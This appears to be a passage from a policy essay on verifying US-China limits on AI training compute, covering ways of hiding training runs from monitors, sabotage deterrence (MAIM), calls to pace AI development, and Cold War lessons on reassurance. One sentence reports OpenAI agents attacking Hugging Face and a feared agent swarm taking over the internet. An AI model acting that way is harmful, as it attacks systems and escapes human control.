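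Computation is reasonable to monitor because a large training run needs many chips in one place and a lot of electricity. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in 29 days, while a cluster of 10,000 would take more than nine months.

The smaller cluster is harder to detect. If a country had a million chips and the secretariat could count them only to within 1%, 10,000 could be missing unnoticed. But a run on fewer chips also takes longer, which leaves more time to catch it. Suppose companies file records monthly, analysts need three weeks to confirm a discrepancy, and a visit takes six weeks to arrange. The whole process would take about three months. By then the run on 100,000 chips would be over, though satellites would probably have spotted a cluster that size. The hidden run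 on 10,000 would still have six months left. Daley stresses that evidence found after somebody has trained and copied the model still provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

A hidden cluster is only one way around the agreement:

| Way around the limit | What might expose it | Why it could still work |
|---|---|---|
| A secret cluster | Power use, satellite images, gaps in chip inventories | A small cluster may fit inside the margin of error |
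| One run split among several firms or countries | Records that link the firms' work | Other countries may not share their records |
| More efficient training methods | Little, since the run stays below the threshold | It is legal |
| More computing when the model is used, not when it is trained | Little, since there is no new training run | It is legal too |

The last two would weaken the agreement even if nobody cheated. If training efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a run using an eighth of the threshold compute could produce a model that once needed the full amount. Daley therefore accepts training compute as a sensible measure in the near term but not as a permanent one. The United States and China would have to revise the threshold regularly, and each revision would give opponents a chance to end the agreement.

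The agreement would also depend on third countries. Chinese companies rent American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, so a deal that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss much of the computing power that concerns Washington.

### Why inspection can frighten both sides

To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, inspectors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. The same information would show a rival how fast the country could assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for military work. This information might also reveal how a leading laboratory organises its research.

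Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley draws on, consider this conflict a main reason arms control is so rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and has only one use, so a rival can count silos from a distance. A fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector has to go into a working factory to find out which. An AI cluster is as easy to spot as a silo, but as with a fermenter, it is hard to tell what it is being used for.

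Better monitoring technology helps only partly, because software that can detect a hidden training run from fragments of data can also use them to work out a laboratory's schedule. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn from its old records with the tools available in five years. It may respond by sharing less, which leaves the other side more uncertain and more inclined to demand access. Daley argues that a monitor with better technology can thus make agreement harder to reach.

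He takes his warning about politics from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. No instrument could show that three was too few, since each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and that year they settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. American opponents of a monitored AI limit could likewise present every imaginable evasion as proof that the limit was unverifiable.

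Daley's remedy is to limit what inspectors learn to what they need to know. Ideally, the secretariat would learn only whether a run exceeded the threshold, and the inspected country could audit what the inspectors had collected and kept. He says researchers have shown ways to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody knows whether these methods would work against a hostile government.

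### When both sides would prefer the deal

Each government would weigh the value of warning against the loss of secrecy. Suppose a government sees a 50% chance of a surprise that would cost it 30 units in emergency spending, so warning is worth 15. Keeping its own training runs secret is worth 8, and inspections would leak other secrets worth 4. It would accept the deal because it gains 15 and gives up 12.

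A country leading in AI has more reason to keep its work secret if its lead could become permanent. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that secrecy would help it win lasting dominance, which it values at 200. Secrecy is then worth 20 more to it, and it refuses the checks. China, as the country behind, would want the warning they provide even more. Daley therefore limits his case to situations where both countries expect development to continue and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a monopoly.

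A balanced agreement normally reveals little about intentions. But if the United States accepted monitoring while it believed that its lead might last, it would be passing up a chance of dominance, which would give the deal some value as reassurance. Beijing can't observe that belief, though, and Washington might instead be signing because it thinks its lead is about to disappear.

By the same reasoning, the leader should become more interested in a deal as the race gets closer. Some Americans drew the opposite conclusion in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed nearly as good as the best American ones. As the Institute for Law & AI describes their argument, China had shown that it could at least match the United States, and losing would be disastrous, so the United States had to race harder. That argument makes sense if the winner's advantage is permanent,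 but otherwise much of the extra effort goes into a lead that neither country can keep.

### Threatening sabotage instead

Fear of sabotage can also limit AI development. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They argue that if one country made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that no country would try because each would know this.

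They describe increasingly violent measures a rival could take against the project. The rival would start by spying. It could then secretly tamper with the training data or make chips fail more often, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Data centres are hard to protect from these measures. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and could bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

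China would not have to judge American intentions under this arrangement, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to feel threatened by a rival's much more powerful AI whether the rival keeps control of it or loses control of it. The two governments would only have to recognise that each could stop the other, and would not need to negotiate a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise suggests that a regime of this kind may arise by default, and that the threat of being stopped could by itself lead countries to police themselves.

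Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep promises to stop developing AI. Under a voluntary moratorium, the major powers would pause once tests showed that a model had some dangerous ability, such as hacking. But their armed forces want those abilities. Without a way to verify a treaty, each side would continue for fear that the other was doing so in secret. They conclude that states will break such treaties unless they are backed by force.

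Their argument is strong against an unverified pause but applies less well to Daley's design. They also want inspections, because a country that relied on spying might attack a data centre that was only running a chatbot. Each side could use the threat of sabotage to demand access. They suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, and that the two sides could build joint off-switches. Their MAIM regime would therefore need much of the same monitoring as Daley's design, but the penalty would be sabotage instead of lost market access.

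However, it has serious drawbacks as a way of reassuring China. The United States would have to prepare attacks on Chinese data centres, let Beijing know it was ready to carry them out, and tolerate Chinese preparations to do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to stay largely defenceless against each other's missiles. They propose a similar understanding not to fortify data centres. This could reassure China, because a United States bent on dominance would want to protect its AI projects from attack. But American companies want better protection against theft, and the same defences would also keep out saboteurs. The United States also withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002.

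The trigger is vague as well. The 2025 paper's clearest case of a destabilising project is one in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. By September 2026 the head of Anthropic was writing that AI companies had begun to move in that direction, and there was no public sign that China had sabotaged an American training run in response. China may have acted secretly, may not have felt threatened enough yet, or may have judged the risk of American retaliation too high. Washington can't know what would lead Beijing to act, and a deterrent works badly when its trigger is unclear.

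### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the best-known proposal in an essay that September.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had behaved in ways that could have been catastrophic in more capable systems. Amodei feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

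Amodei does not propose to stop training. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three parts:

- Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
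- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first at once, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted restrictions on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November, Amodei (2026) again argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also rejected a full pause, partly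 because he believed authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

He combines the two because chip controls might make a slowdown politically possible by holding China back too. If the United States were eight months ahead and slowed to half speed while China didn't, China would draw level in 16 months, and an American government that feared this would refuse to slow down. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, similarly recommend both technology for verifying agreements between distrustful parties and a longer American lead, which would allow more time to manage risks and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with rules inside the United States and later expanding them into an international effort. It argues that the domestic rules would slow China as well, because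 American companies would have less capable models for Chinese companies to draw on.

If both countries slowed AI development to half speed, China would need 16 months instead of eight to reach the point where the United States is today. This would double the American lead measured in time, and chip controls would lengthen it further. China would share the safety benefits, which could be large, but it would also spend longer exposed to a stronger rival whose intentions it doubts.

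### How Beijing and Washington replied

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to a question about Amodei's essay by calling for all parties to work together. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. He rejected the proposal's terms and offered no slower timetable of China's own.

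The state-run Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the editorial's claim that the essay's real aim was to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The editorial also argued that shutting China out of global innovation would raise the risk that somebody loses control of AI. Advocates of chip controls should answer this last argument, since an escaped Chinese system could do as much damage as an American one.

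Amodei runs a company and does not speak for the government, but a Chinese reader could find the same combination of safety and superiority in other American texts. In May, Anthropic had published two scenarios for 2028 in which it referred to American "tools for AI dominance" and urged the United States not to help the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Days before Amodei's essay, three US security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, and China's commerce ministry had replied that the United States wanted to monopolise the industry.

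Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting the computing power needed to build it, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei's plan doesn't answer this well, because China would help the United States slow down safely but would have no way to stop being second. One possible answer is to trade chips for monitoring, so that China gains computing power as it opens its training runs to inspection.

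In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), law professor Peter Salib proposes pressure instead. He expects Beijing to reject any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. A threat might get China to negotiate, but it would not reassure Beijing about American intentions, and China has shown with rare earths that it can throttle trade too.

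Trump rejected the slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He told reporters that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". By Daley's reasoning, a leader who believes this should refuse monitoring, because it would warn the other side and give it a chance to catch up before the race was over.

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump described super intelligence as almost entirely good, with some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. He opposed "globalist" regulation and anything else that could control or restrain the technology, and said the United States would not let it happen, Interfax-Ukraine reports. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence when he met Xi, but its account describes no mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump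 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July, Xi had asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai.

Xi wants common rules but has not offered to slow AI development, and Trump wants neither. Daley's design fits these positions better than pacing does, because it would let both countries develop AI as fast as they liked. Trump could also present a deal between two presidents as the opposite of globalist regulation. But a joint secretariat with a right to request visits to American data centres would be hard to reconcile with his promise to let nothing control the technology.

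### Small steps that could come first

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI through their company Gladstone AI, think a treaty is out of reach. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an October 2026 interview, Jeremie Harris says this is because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects action only after an AI disaster that kills many people, when Trump would ask Xi directly for a halt, and he warns that the technology to verify a Chinese halt does not yet exist. If he is right, the two governments would be trying to improvise inspections during a catastrophe. That risk is a good reason to develop the tools beforehand, even for those who doubt his forecast.

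Joint testing would probably be the best start. American and Chinese engineers could build a modest cluster from older chips, with no secrets on it. One team would try to hide a training run and the other would try to find it. Both would record what the monitors missed, how long they took and what other information they picked up. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. It spent two decades developing methods later used in the verification system of the 1996 test ban treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles, and he suggests that parallel national or unofficial exercises could come first. Neither government would have to limit anything, and even a failed test would show which methods not to rely on.

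The existing official dialogue could oversee this work. The Institute for Progress recommends using it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare for verification. Agreement on general principles should be possible. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Concern about transparency to users was one of the strongest matches. The comparison left out international declarations, so the overlap reflects what each side wrote mainly for its own public. But the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump returned to office. The two countries could also both want reliable chatbots and still disagree completely about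 limits on training.

Advance notice of very large training runs would be a modest next step. Each government could tell the other when one of its companies was about to begin a run above the threshold, giving only the month, approximate size and country. The Cold War blocs exchanged similar notices of military exercises. Without inspections, a government could easily fake its notices, but not indefinitely. If a company released a model that clearly needed more computing than anyone had declared, the other side would know that the notices had been wrong. Because that discovery would come too late to serve as a warning, notices could not support a ban, though they could show good faith over time.

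Outside evaluators could also help verify limits. Anthropic says it has begun to work with them, and the White House accord of September encouraged similar steps across the American industry. If Chinese laboratories did the same, each country's evaluators could confirm to the other that a training run had stayed within its declared size. Beijing would have little reason to trust American evaluators chosen by American companies, and Washington would trust Chinese evaluators even less. The two governments could reduce this distrust by letting each side pick from the other's list of evaluators, or by having both sets of evaluators check the same records.

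Chip exports offer the most direct exchange. The November rule already requires licences for large clusters that Chinese companies rent abroad. Washington could approve some of these rentals if the customer kept tamper-evident records of its training runs, and in return it could supply the same kind of records for American clusters of equal size. China would gain computing power, and both sides would get practice at checking each other. American officials would object to sharing records from any American cluster, but they could begin with one that did only commercial work. If China refused to let its companies keep the records, Washington could withhold the licences without having revealed anything.

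## Reassurance against deep distrust: the Soviet concessions and Chinese doubts today

China might remain just as distrustful if the United States offered any of the measures discussed so far. American officials once held a similarly settled view of the Soviet Union. President Reagan called it an "evil empire" in 1983 but took the phrase back in Red Square in 1988. Between those two statements, Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions that few governments have matched in peacetime. Scholars who think signals can overcome deep distrust usually cite his concessions first.

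### What Gorbachev gave up

Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and began with gestures that required relatively little sacrifice. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan's officials treated the offer as propaganda and declined it.

Gorbachev conceded much more in the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which he and Reagan signed on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846. Moscow had resisted intrusive inspections for most of the Cold War, but American inspectors could now visit Soviet missile sites at short notice and watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Yoder argues that terms reassure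 a rival when they favour it, and the treaty's terms clearly favoured the United States.

Gorbachev then ended the occupation of Afghanistan, which American officials had cited for years as proof of Soviet expansionism. About 100,000 Soviet troops began to leave in May 1988, and the last crossed the border on 15 February 1989.

On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would have 10,000 fewer tanks in Europe, and would bring home 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The withdrawal included units trained to cross rivers under fire, which an invader needs more than a defender does. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, notes that the cuts went 20% beyond the most that Western negotiators had demanded. (He puts the withdrawal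 from Eastern Europe at 240,000 troops, a figure that appears to include the European part of the Soviet Union.)

Some of the earliest Soviet changes to impress Americans were domestic reforms. In December 1986 Gorbachev let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile, and over the next two years he loosened censorship and let more Soviet Jews emigrate. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, later wrote that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. Reforms like these are easier to offer than arms cuts because a rival can do little to exploit them. An American equivalent might be a law limiting how intelligence agencies use AI, which Congress could pass mainly to protect Americans.

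### When American officials changed their minds

Bowen used American archives to study nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States between 1955 and 1988. He finds that American officials could recognise that a step was meant to reassure them without changing their view of Soviet aims. After Gorbachev's UN speech, they quickly accepted that he was trying to reassure them, but President George H. W. Bush took another year to start believing that Soviet intentions had changed.

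By Bowen's account, Reagan's assessment began to shift earlier, in 1987, after he had met Gorbachev several times, and he withdrew the phrase "evil empire" in May 1988. Intelligence analysts were slower, judging in an estimate dated 1 December 1988 that Gorbachev's reforms had not changed the basic elements of Soviet defence policy. Gorbachev announced his troop cuts six days later. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told senators that if his office had predicted such a cut a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy".

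Bush had been Reagan's vice president for eight years, but he thought Reagan had gone too far and paused relations with Moscow while his staff reviewed them. In January 1989 his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that Gorbachev wanted to use a "peace offensive" to make trouble in the Western alliance. In April intelligence analysts accepted that Gorbachev's reforms were sincere but doubted that he could sustain them. In May Bush said that Moscow had to earn a new relationship because "promises are never enough". A directive he approved in September called for changes in Soviet forces and institutions that Moscow could reverse only at great cost.

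By October, American intelligence had confirmed that the Soviet troops were leaving as promised, but the analysts added that most of what the Soviets were doing made military sense.

Bush began to revise his view only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a year after the UN speech, two years after the INF treaty and more than four and a half years after Gorbachev took power. The Berlin Wall had opened three weeks earlier, and Soviet troops had stayed in their barracks while communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Bush had seen Gorbachev accept the loss of an empire, which is much stronger evidence than any gesture. China can't expect comparable evidence about American AI in time to act on it.

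Bowen argues that officials believe a signal when they see the leader risk his own position to send it. Gorbachev's generals opposed the troop cuts, and he got the leadership's consent by outlining his plan without the numbers. The risk he took persuaded Americans that he was sincere, but it also made them fear that hardliners would remove him and reverse his policies. Hardliners did attempt a coup in August 1991.

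An American president who forced a concession on AI chips through a hostile Congress would face the same problem. Beijing could see that he was sincere, but it could also see how much support a successor would have for reversing the concession.

### Soviet decline as the rival explanation

Gorbachev may have had little choice. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) sets out a version of this argument in which the Soviet economy could not support another arms race, so Moscow sought an accommodation with the West. When East Germany collapsed, the Soviet Union could not stop German unification without risking war. It accepted a united Germany inside NATO in return for a declaration of friendship and economic aid far too small to rescue it.

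Forsberg thinks Soviet weakness explains only part of this. Gorbachev gave way over Germany but refused to give Japan the Kurile Islands, which Soviet troops had seized in 1945, even though the stakes were higher in Germany and Japan was about as powerful as West Germany. Forsberg attributes the difference largely to trust, which had developed between Moscow and Bonn but not between Moscow and Tokyo. The comparison shows that a declining state still makes choices, but it concerns Soviet trust in Germany and Japan, so it can't settle how much of the American change of mind came from Soviet decline.

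Economic decline makes a state's concessions weaker evidence of good intentions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a security-seeking Soviet Union would have cut its army with probability 0.6. A dominance-seeking one might have done so with probability 0.1 if its economy was healthy, but 0.4 if it was nearly bankrupt and wanted to buy time. The cut would then be six times as likely from a security-seeker as from a dominance-seeker with a healthy economy, but only one and a half times as likely as from a nearly bankrupt one. Some of Bush's intelligence analysts reasoned this way when they described Gorbachev's policies as a search for breathing space.

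A state's decline can also calm its rival directly, since a state that lacks the means to attack is less dangerous whatever it wants. Americans may have relaxed in 1990 partly because Soviet power was disappearing, and partly because the collapse of the Soviet alliance made it very hard for Moscow to return to its old policy.

Unlike the Soviet Union, a United States that is ahead in AI would have no economic crisis forcing it to license chips or open its data centres to inspectors, so Beijing would have less reason to dismiss a real concession as a retreat. In that respect, an American concession could be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a Soviet one. But Washington also has much less reason to make one, and the United States would still be powerful afterwards, so China would have to rely entirely on its judgment of American intentions. The Soviet case offers no example of a state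 that reassured its rival while pulling further ahead.

Chinese leaders have drawn their own lesson from Gorbachev. In December 2012 Xi Jinping reportedly told officials that nobody had been "man enough" to resist when the Soviet Communist Party fell. Leaders who remember Gorbachev's concessions as the start of a catastrophe may be slow to match American restraint, even if they believe it is genuine.

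### Laboratory tests of reassurance

Experiments can vary one condition at a time, whereas historians can't rerun the Cold War with a richer Soviet Union. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random and made each one benign or hostile. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. In each of two rounds, each player chose whether to cooperate.

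In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated and 67 cents for cheating a partner who cooperated. For a hostile player, these two amounts were reversed. Players of either type received 33 cents if neither cooperated, and nothing if they cooperated and their partner cheated. The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2, which determined how much a player risked by cooperating in that round. Between rounds, each player saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type.

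Suppose the chance of a benign partner is one in three. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up 33 cents times the multiplier. The deception brings an extra 67 cents in the second round if the partner is benign, or 22 cents on average, so it is worthwhile only if the multiplier is below about 0.67. A benign player who cooperates in the first round loses an average of 11 cents times the multiplier and gains an average of 22 cents from the cooperation that may follow, so cooperating is worthwhile up to a multiplier of 2. Between 0.67 and 2, only a benign player should cooperate in the first round, so a player who sees the partner cooperate can be sure that the partner is benign.

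The players behaved roughly as Kydd's model predicts, but the effects were much smaller. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative gestures when the multiplier was 0.2 and nearly 85% when it was 2, so riskier gestures were better evidence that a player was benign. But fewer players were willing to make them. In the second round, benign pairs cooperated most often when the first gesture had been of medium size.

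According to the model, two benign players should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and multiplier. The highest actual cooperation rate for any multiplier was just over 40%. Even when players knew their partner had a two-thirds chance of being benign, the rate peaked at 54%. When the chance was one-third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even with medium-sized gestures.

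Many players were more suspicious than the evidence justified. When cooperating in the first round would have raised benign players' expected earnings, they refused 43% of the time. In one such case, refusing reduced their expected earnings from 91 cents to 65. Those who refused also learned less from a partner's cooperation. Their confidence that the partner was benign rose by 19 percentage points, against 25 for those who had cooperated, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79%.

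Yoder and Haynes conclude that costly signals ease the security dilemma but do not remove it. They acknowledge that officials might reason more carefully than students. But the students were playing for a dollar, and they knew the true odds that their partner was benign, which Beijing cannot know about Washington.

Other experiments suggest that a signal's effect depends on who receives it. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used two survey experiments to study how the American public interpreted Iran's concessions in the 2015 nuclear deal. Doves, who needed reassurance least, were more likely than hawks to change their beliefs, so the same concessions pushed the two groups further apart. If Chinese officials react the same way, an American concession would mainly persuade those who already wanted to work with Washington. It might help them win an argument in Beijing,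 but it could also make their opponents more suspicious of them.

Kertzer and other co-authors have also compared groups with individuals in a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve. Groups initially thought the adversary more resolute than individuals did, and new information changed their minds less. Leaders in Beijing and Washington also tend to judge a rival in small groups, so their first impressions may be harder to change than studies of individuals suggest, although the experiment tested judgments of resolve rather than hostility.

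### How a strong prior discounts a signal

Suspicious observers usually accept that a concession happened but find a reason why a hostile state would have made it too. American officials did this with Soviet concessions for decades.

In April 1953, weeks after Stalin's death, President Eisenhower named a treaty to end the occupation of Austria as one of the acts that would show Soviet sincerity. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called Austria the clearest test of Soviet intentions after Korea. Moscow passed the test in May 1955, when it signed a treaty and agreed to withdraw its troops. By then, Bowen reports, American officials had decided that the withdrawal cost the Soviet leaders little and was probably a manoeuvre over Germany. They explained away later steps as well:

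| Soviet step | Reasons American officials gave for discounting it |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal from Austria, 1955 | A bargaining ploy over Germany that Moscow could easily reverse |
| Cut of 300,000 troops, 1958 | New weapons made it feasible, and it would help the economy |
| Cut of 1.2 million troops, 1960 | Nuclear missiles would replace the soldiers |
| Cut of 500,000 troops, 1988 | A chance to modernise the army, under a leader who might soon fall |

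These explanations had some basis, since Nikita Khrushchev did intend to rely on missiles in 1960 and had threatened the Western position in Berlin little more than a year before. But his cut was more than twice the size of Gorbachev's, and it angered the army that had helped him survive an attempt to remove him in 1957. Washington still offered nothing in return. Eisenhower worried that there might be "one lie out of twelve truths". In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane that he had sent to check its missile programme.

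In the formula used earlier, each such explanation raises the probability that a dominance-seeker would have taken the step. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while a security-seeker's stays at 0.6, a security-seeker is only twice as likely as a dominance-seeker to take the step, down from six times. An observer can calculate correctly and still barely change their view, because their distrust shaped those probabilities before the concession was made.

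Chinese officials have treated some American assurances as tactics. In March 2023 Foreign Minister Qin Gang said that Washington's statements about wanting "guardrails" and not seeking conflict really meant that China should not respond, in words or actions, when others slandered or attacked it. Three months later, after Western governments had replaced talk of "decoupling" from China with the milder "de-risking", Premier Li Qiang called de-risking a "false proposition". Treasury Secretary Bessent was still distinguishing between decoupling and de-risking with Beijing in November 2026.

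These were reactions to words, which China had good reason to discount. It had similar reason to discount the H20 sales, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick had presented them as part of a trade deal.

Beijing may also expect a concession to last only until the president who made it leaves office. China helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump later abandoned. Trump's hawkish reputation may add to the difficulty. He could probably win American hawks' support for a concession more easily than a dovish president could, but foreign governments have often doubted overtures from leaders seen as hawks. Fidel Castro's approaches to the United States achieved little, for example, while the more dovish West German chancellor Willy Brandt began a reconciliation with Eastern Europe.

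Chinese officials' public statements may be a bargaining position. Beijing also accepted the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons and agreed to a channel for AI incidents, so its distrust does not rule out cooperation. But neither step required Beijing to believe that American intentions were good.

### Starting from a 5% prior

Suppose that Beijing sees only a 5% chance that Washington is security-seeking, instead of the 20% in the first example. Washington takes the same costly step, which a security-seeker would take with probability 0.6 and a dominance-seeker with probability 0.1:

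(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.125 = 24%

Beijing's confidence has risen almost fivefold, but it is still well below the 50% at which China would reciprocate. An American official who looked only at Chinese policy would see no effect and might conclude that reassurance was useless. If Washington then takes a second, independent step with the same probabilities, the result is:

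(0.24 × 0.6) ÷ (0.24 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.1) = 0.144 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 65%

China now reciprocates, so a government that gave up after the first step would have stopped just before the policy worked. Gorbachev kept making concessions through a year when Bush mostly asked for more. An American president would probably need similar patience while Congress kept asking what China had given in return.

A second conciliatory step counts fully as evidence of US intentions only if it is independent of the first. Two chip licences granted under one trade deal are closer to a single piece of evidence, because the same commercial motive would explain both. A chip licence and a law limiting secret AI weapons would be more persuasive together, because a country seeking dominance would need a different reason for each.

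A contrary act can undo the gain. If Washington does something that a government seeking dominance would be six times as likely to do as one that isn't, Beijing's confidence falls from 65% back to 24%, or from 24% back to 5%. This is a serious problem for a large government because one department can issue a chip rule three days before a summit, while a costly concession requires the president, Congress and several departments to act.

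Discounting also means that reassurance takes more steps. If Beijing thinks a security-seeker is only twice as likely as a dominance-seeker to take each step, it would need to see five independent steps, not two, for its confidence to pass 50%. And if Beijing credits the concessions to the president personally, his departure could undo much of their effect. Suppose Beijing has 65% confidence in this president but sees an even chance that the next one will be someone in whom it has only 5% confidence. Its confidence in the United States after the election would then be (0.5 × 0.65) + (0.5 × 0.05), or 35%, which is again too low.

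Kydd's model implies that some size of gesture will work however little the two sides trust each other, but at 5% trust the range of sizes that work is narrow. With the payoffs from the Purdue experiment and equal distrust on both sides, a hostile player would fake any gesture worth less than 10% of the final stakes, and a benign player wouldn't risk one worth more than about 11%. No government can measure a concession that precisely. The range is wider for steps that a rival can't easily exploit, because an honest government can risk making them large. That is another reason to look at American laws on surveillance, covert action and secret weapons, which might reassure China more at the start than a risky military concession would.

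### What Chinese writers ask for

Chinese authors have suggested some steps that would help, though they do not all expect trust to follow. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. If she is right, Beijing may turn down the small verified steps Washington would use to build trust. She also writes that each side first asks whether any proposal helps the other side.

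Xiao nevertheless considers limited cooperation feasible. The United States and China could exchange information about AI failures and accidents, agree on basic safety principles for high-risk uses, hold technical talks on misuse and keep communication open in a crisis. She thinks strategic trust on AI is unrealistic for now, and these measures would be meant to make miscalculation less likely. That goal is more modest than the one in her essay four months earlier, which called rebuilding basic trust the only viable path.

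Beijing would learn more about American intentions from her earlier proposal, a fixed list of areas too sensitive for cooperation, than from an exchange of accident reports. If the United States were seeking dominance, it would be tempted to add a product to the list whenever Chinese companies began to catch up. But an unchanged list would reassure Beijing only slowly, and a single unexplained addition could undo several years of reassurance.

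Wang Jisi of Peking University, one of China's best-known scholars of the United States, has stressed the security of Communist Party rule. In a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he described an implicit understanding, which lasted until about 2017, that the United States would not openly try to destabilise China's internal order and China would not deliberately weaken the US-led international order. Restoring that understanding would require something like the assurance that Brundage and Werner propose, but China would also have to accept a good deal of American leadership abroad.

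The Chinese government made a more specific request in July 2024, when it proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. China has made that promise unilaterally since 1964. The United States did not take up the proposal, partly because allies such as Japan and South Korea rely on the possibility that it would use nuclear weapons first to defend them. By Yoder's reasoning, an American promise would be informative partly because it would strain those alliances.

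China could not verify the promise, and it would not cover a disarming attack with AI-guided conventional weapons. American officials have similar doubts about China's own promise because its arsenal is growing quickly. Washington could still respond to the proposal by asking how each country would behave in a crisis, including how it would use AI in warning and targeting, and by offering to answer first.
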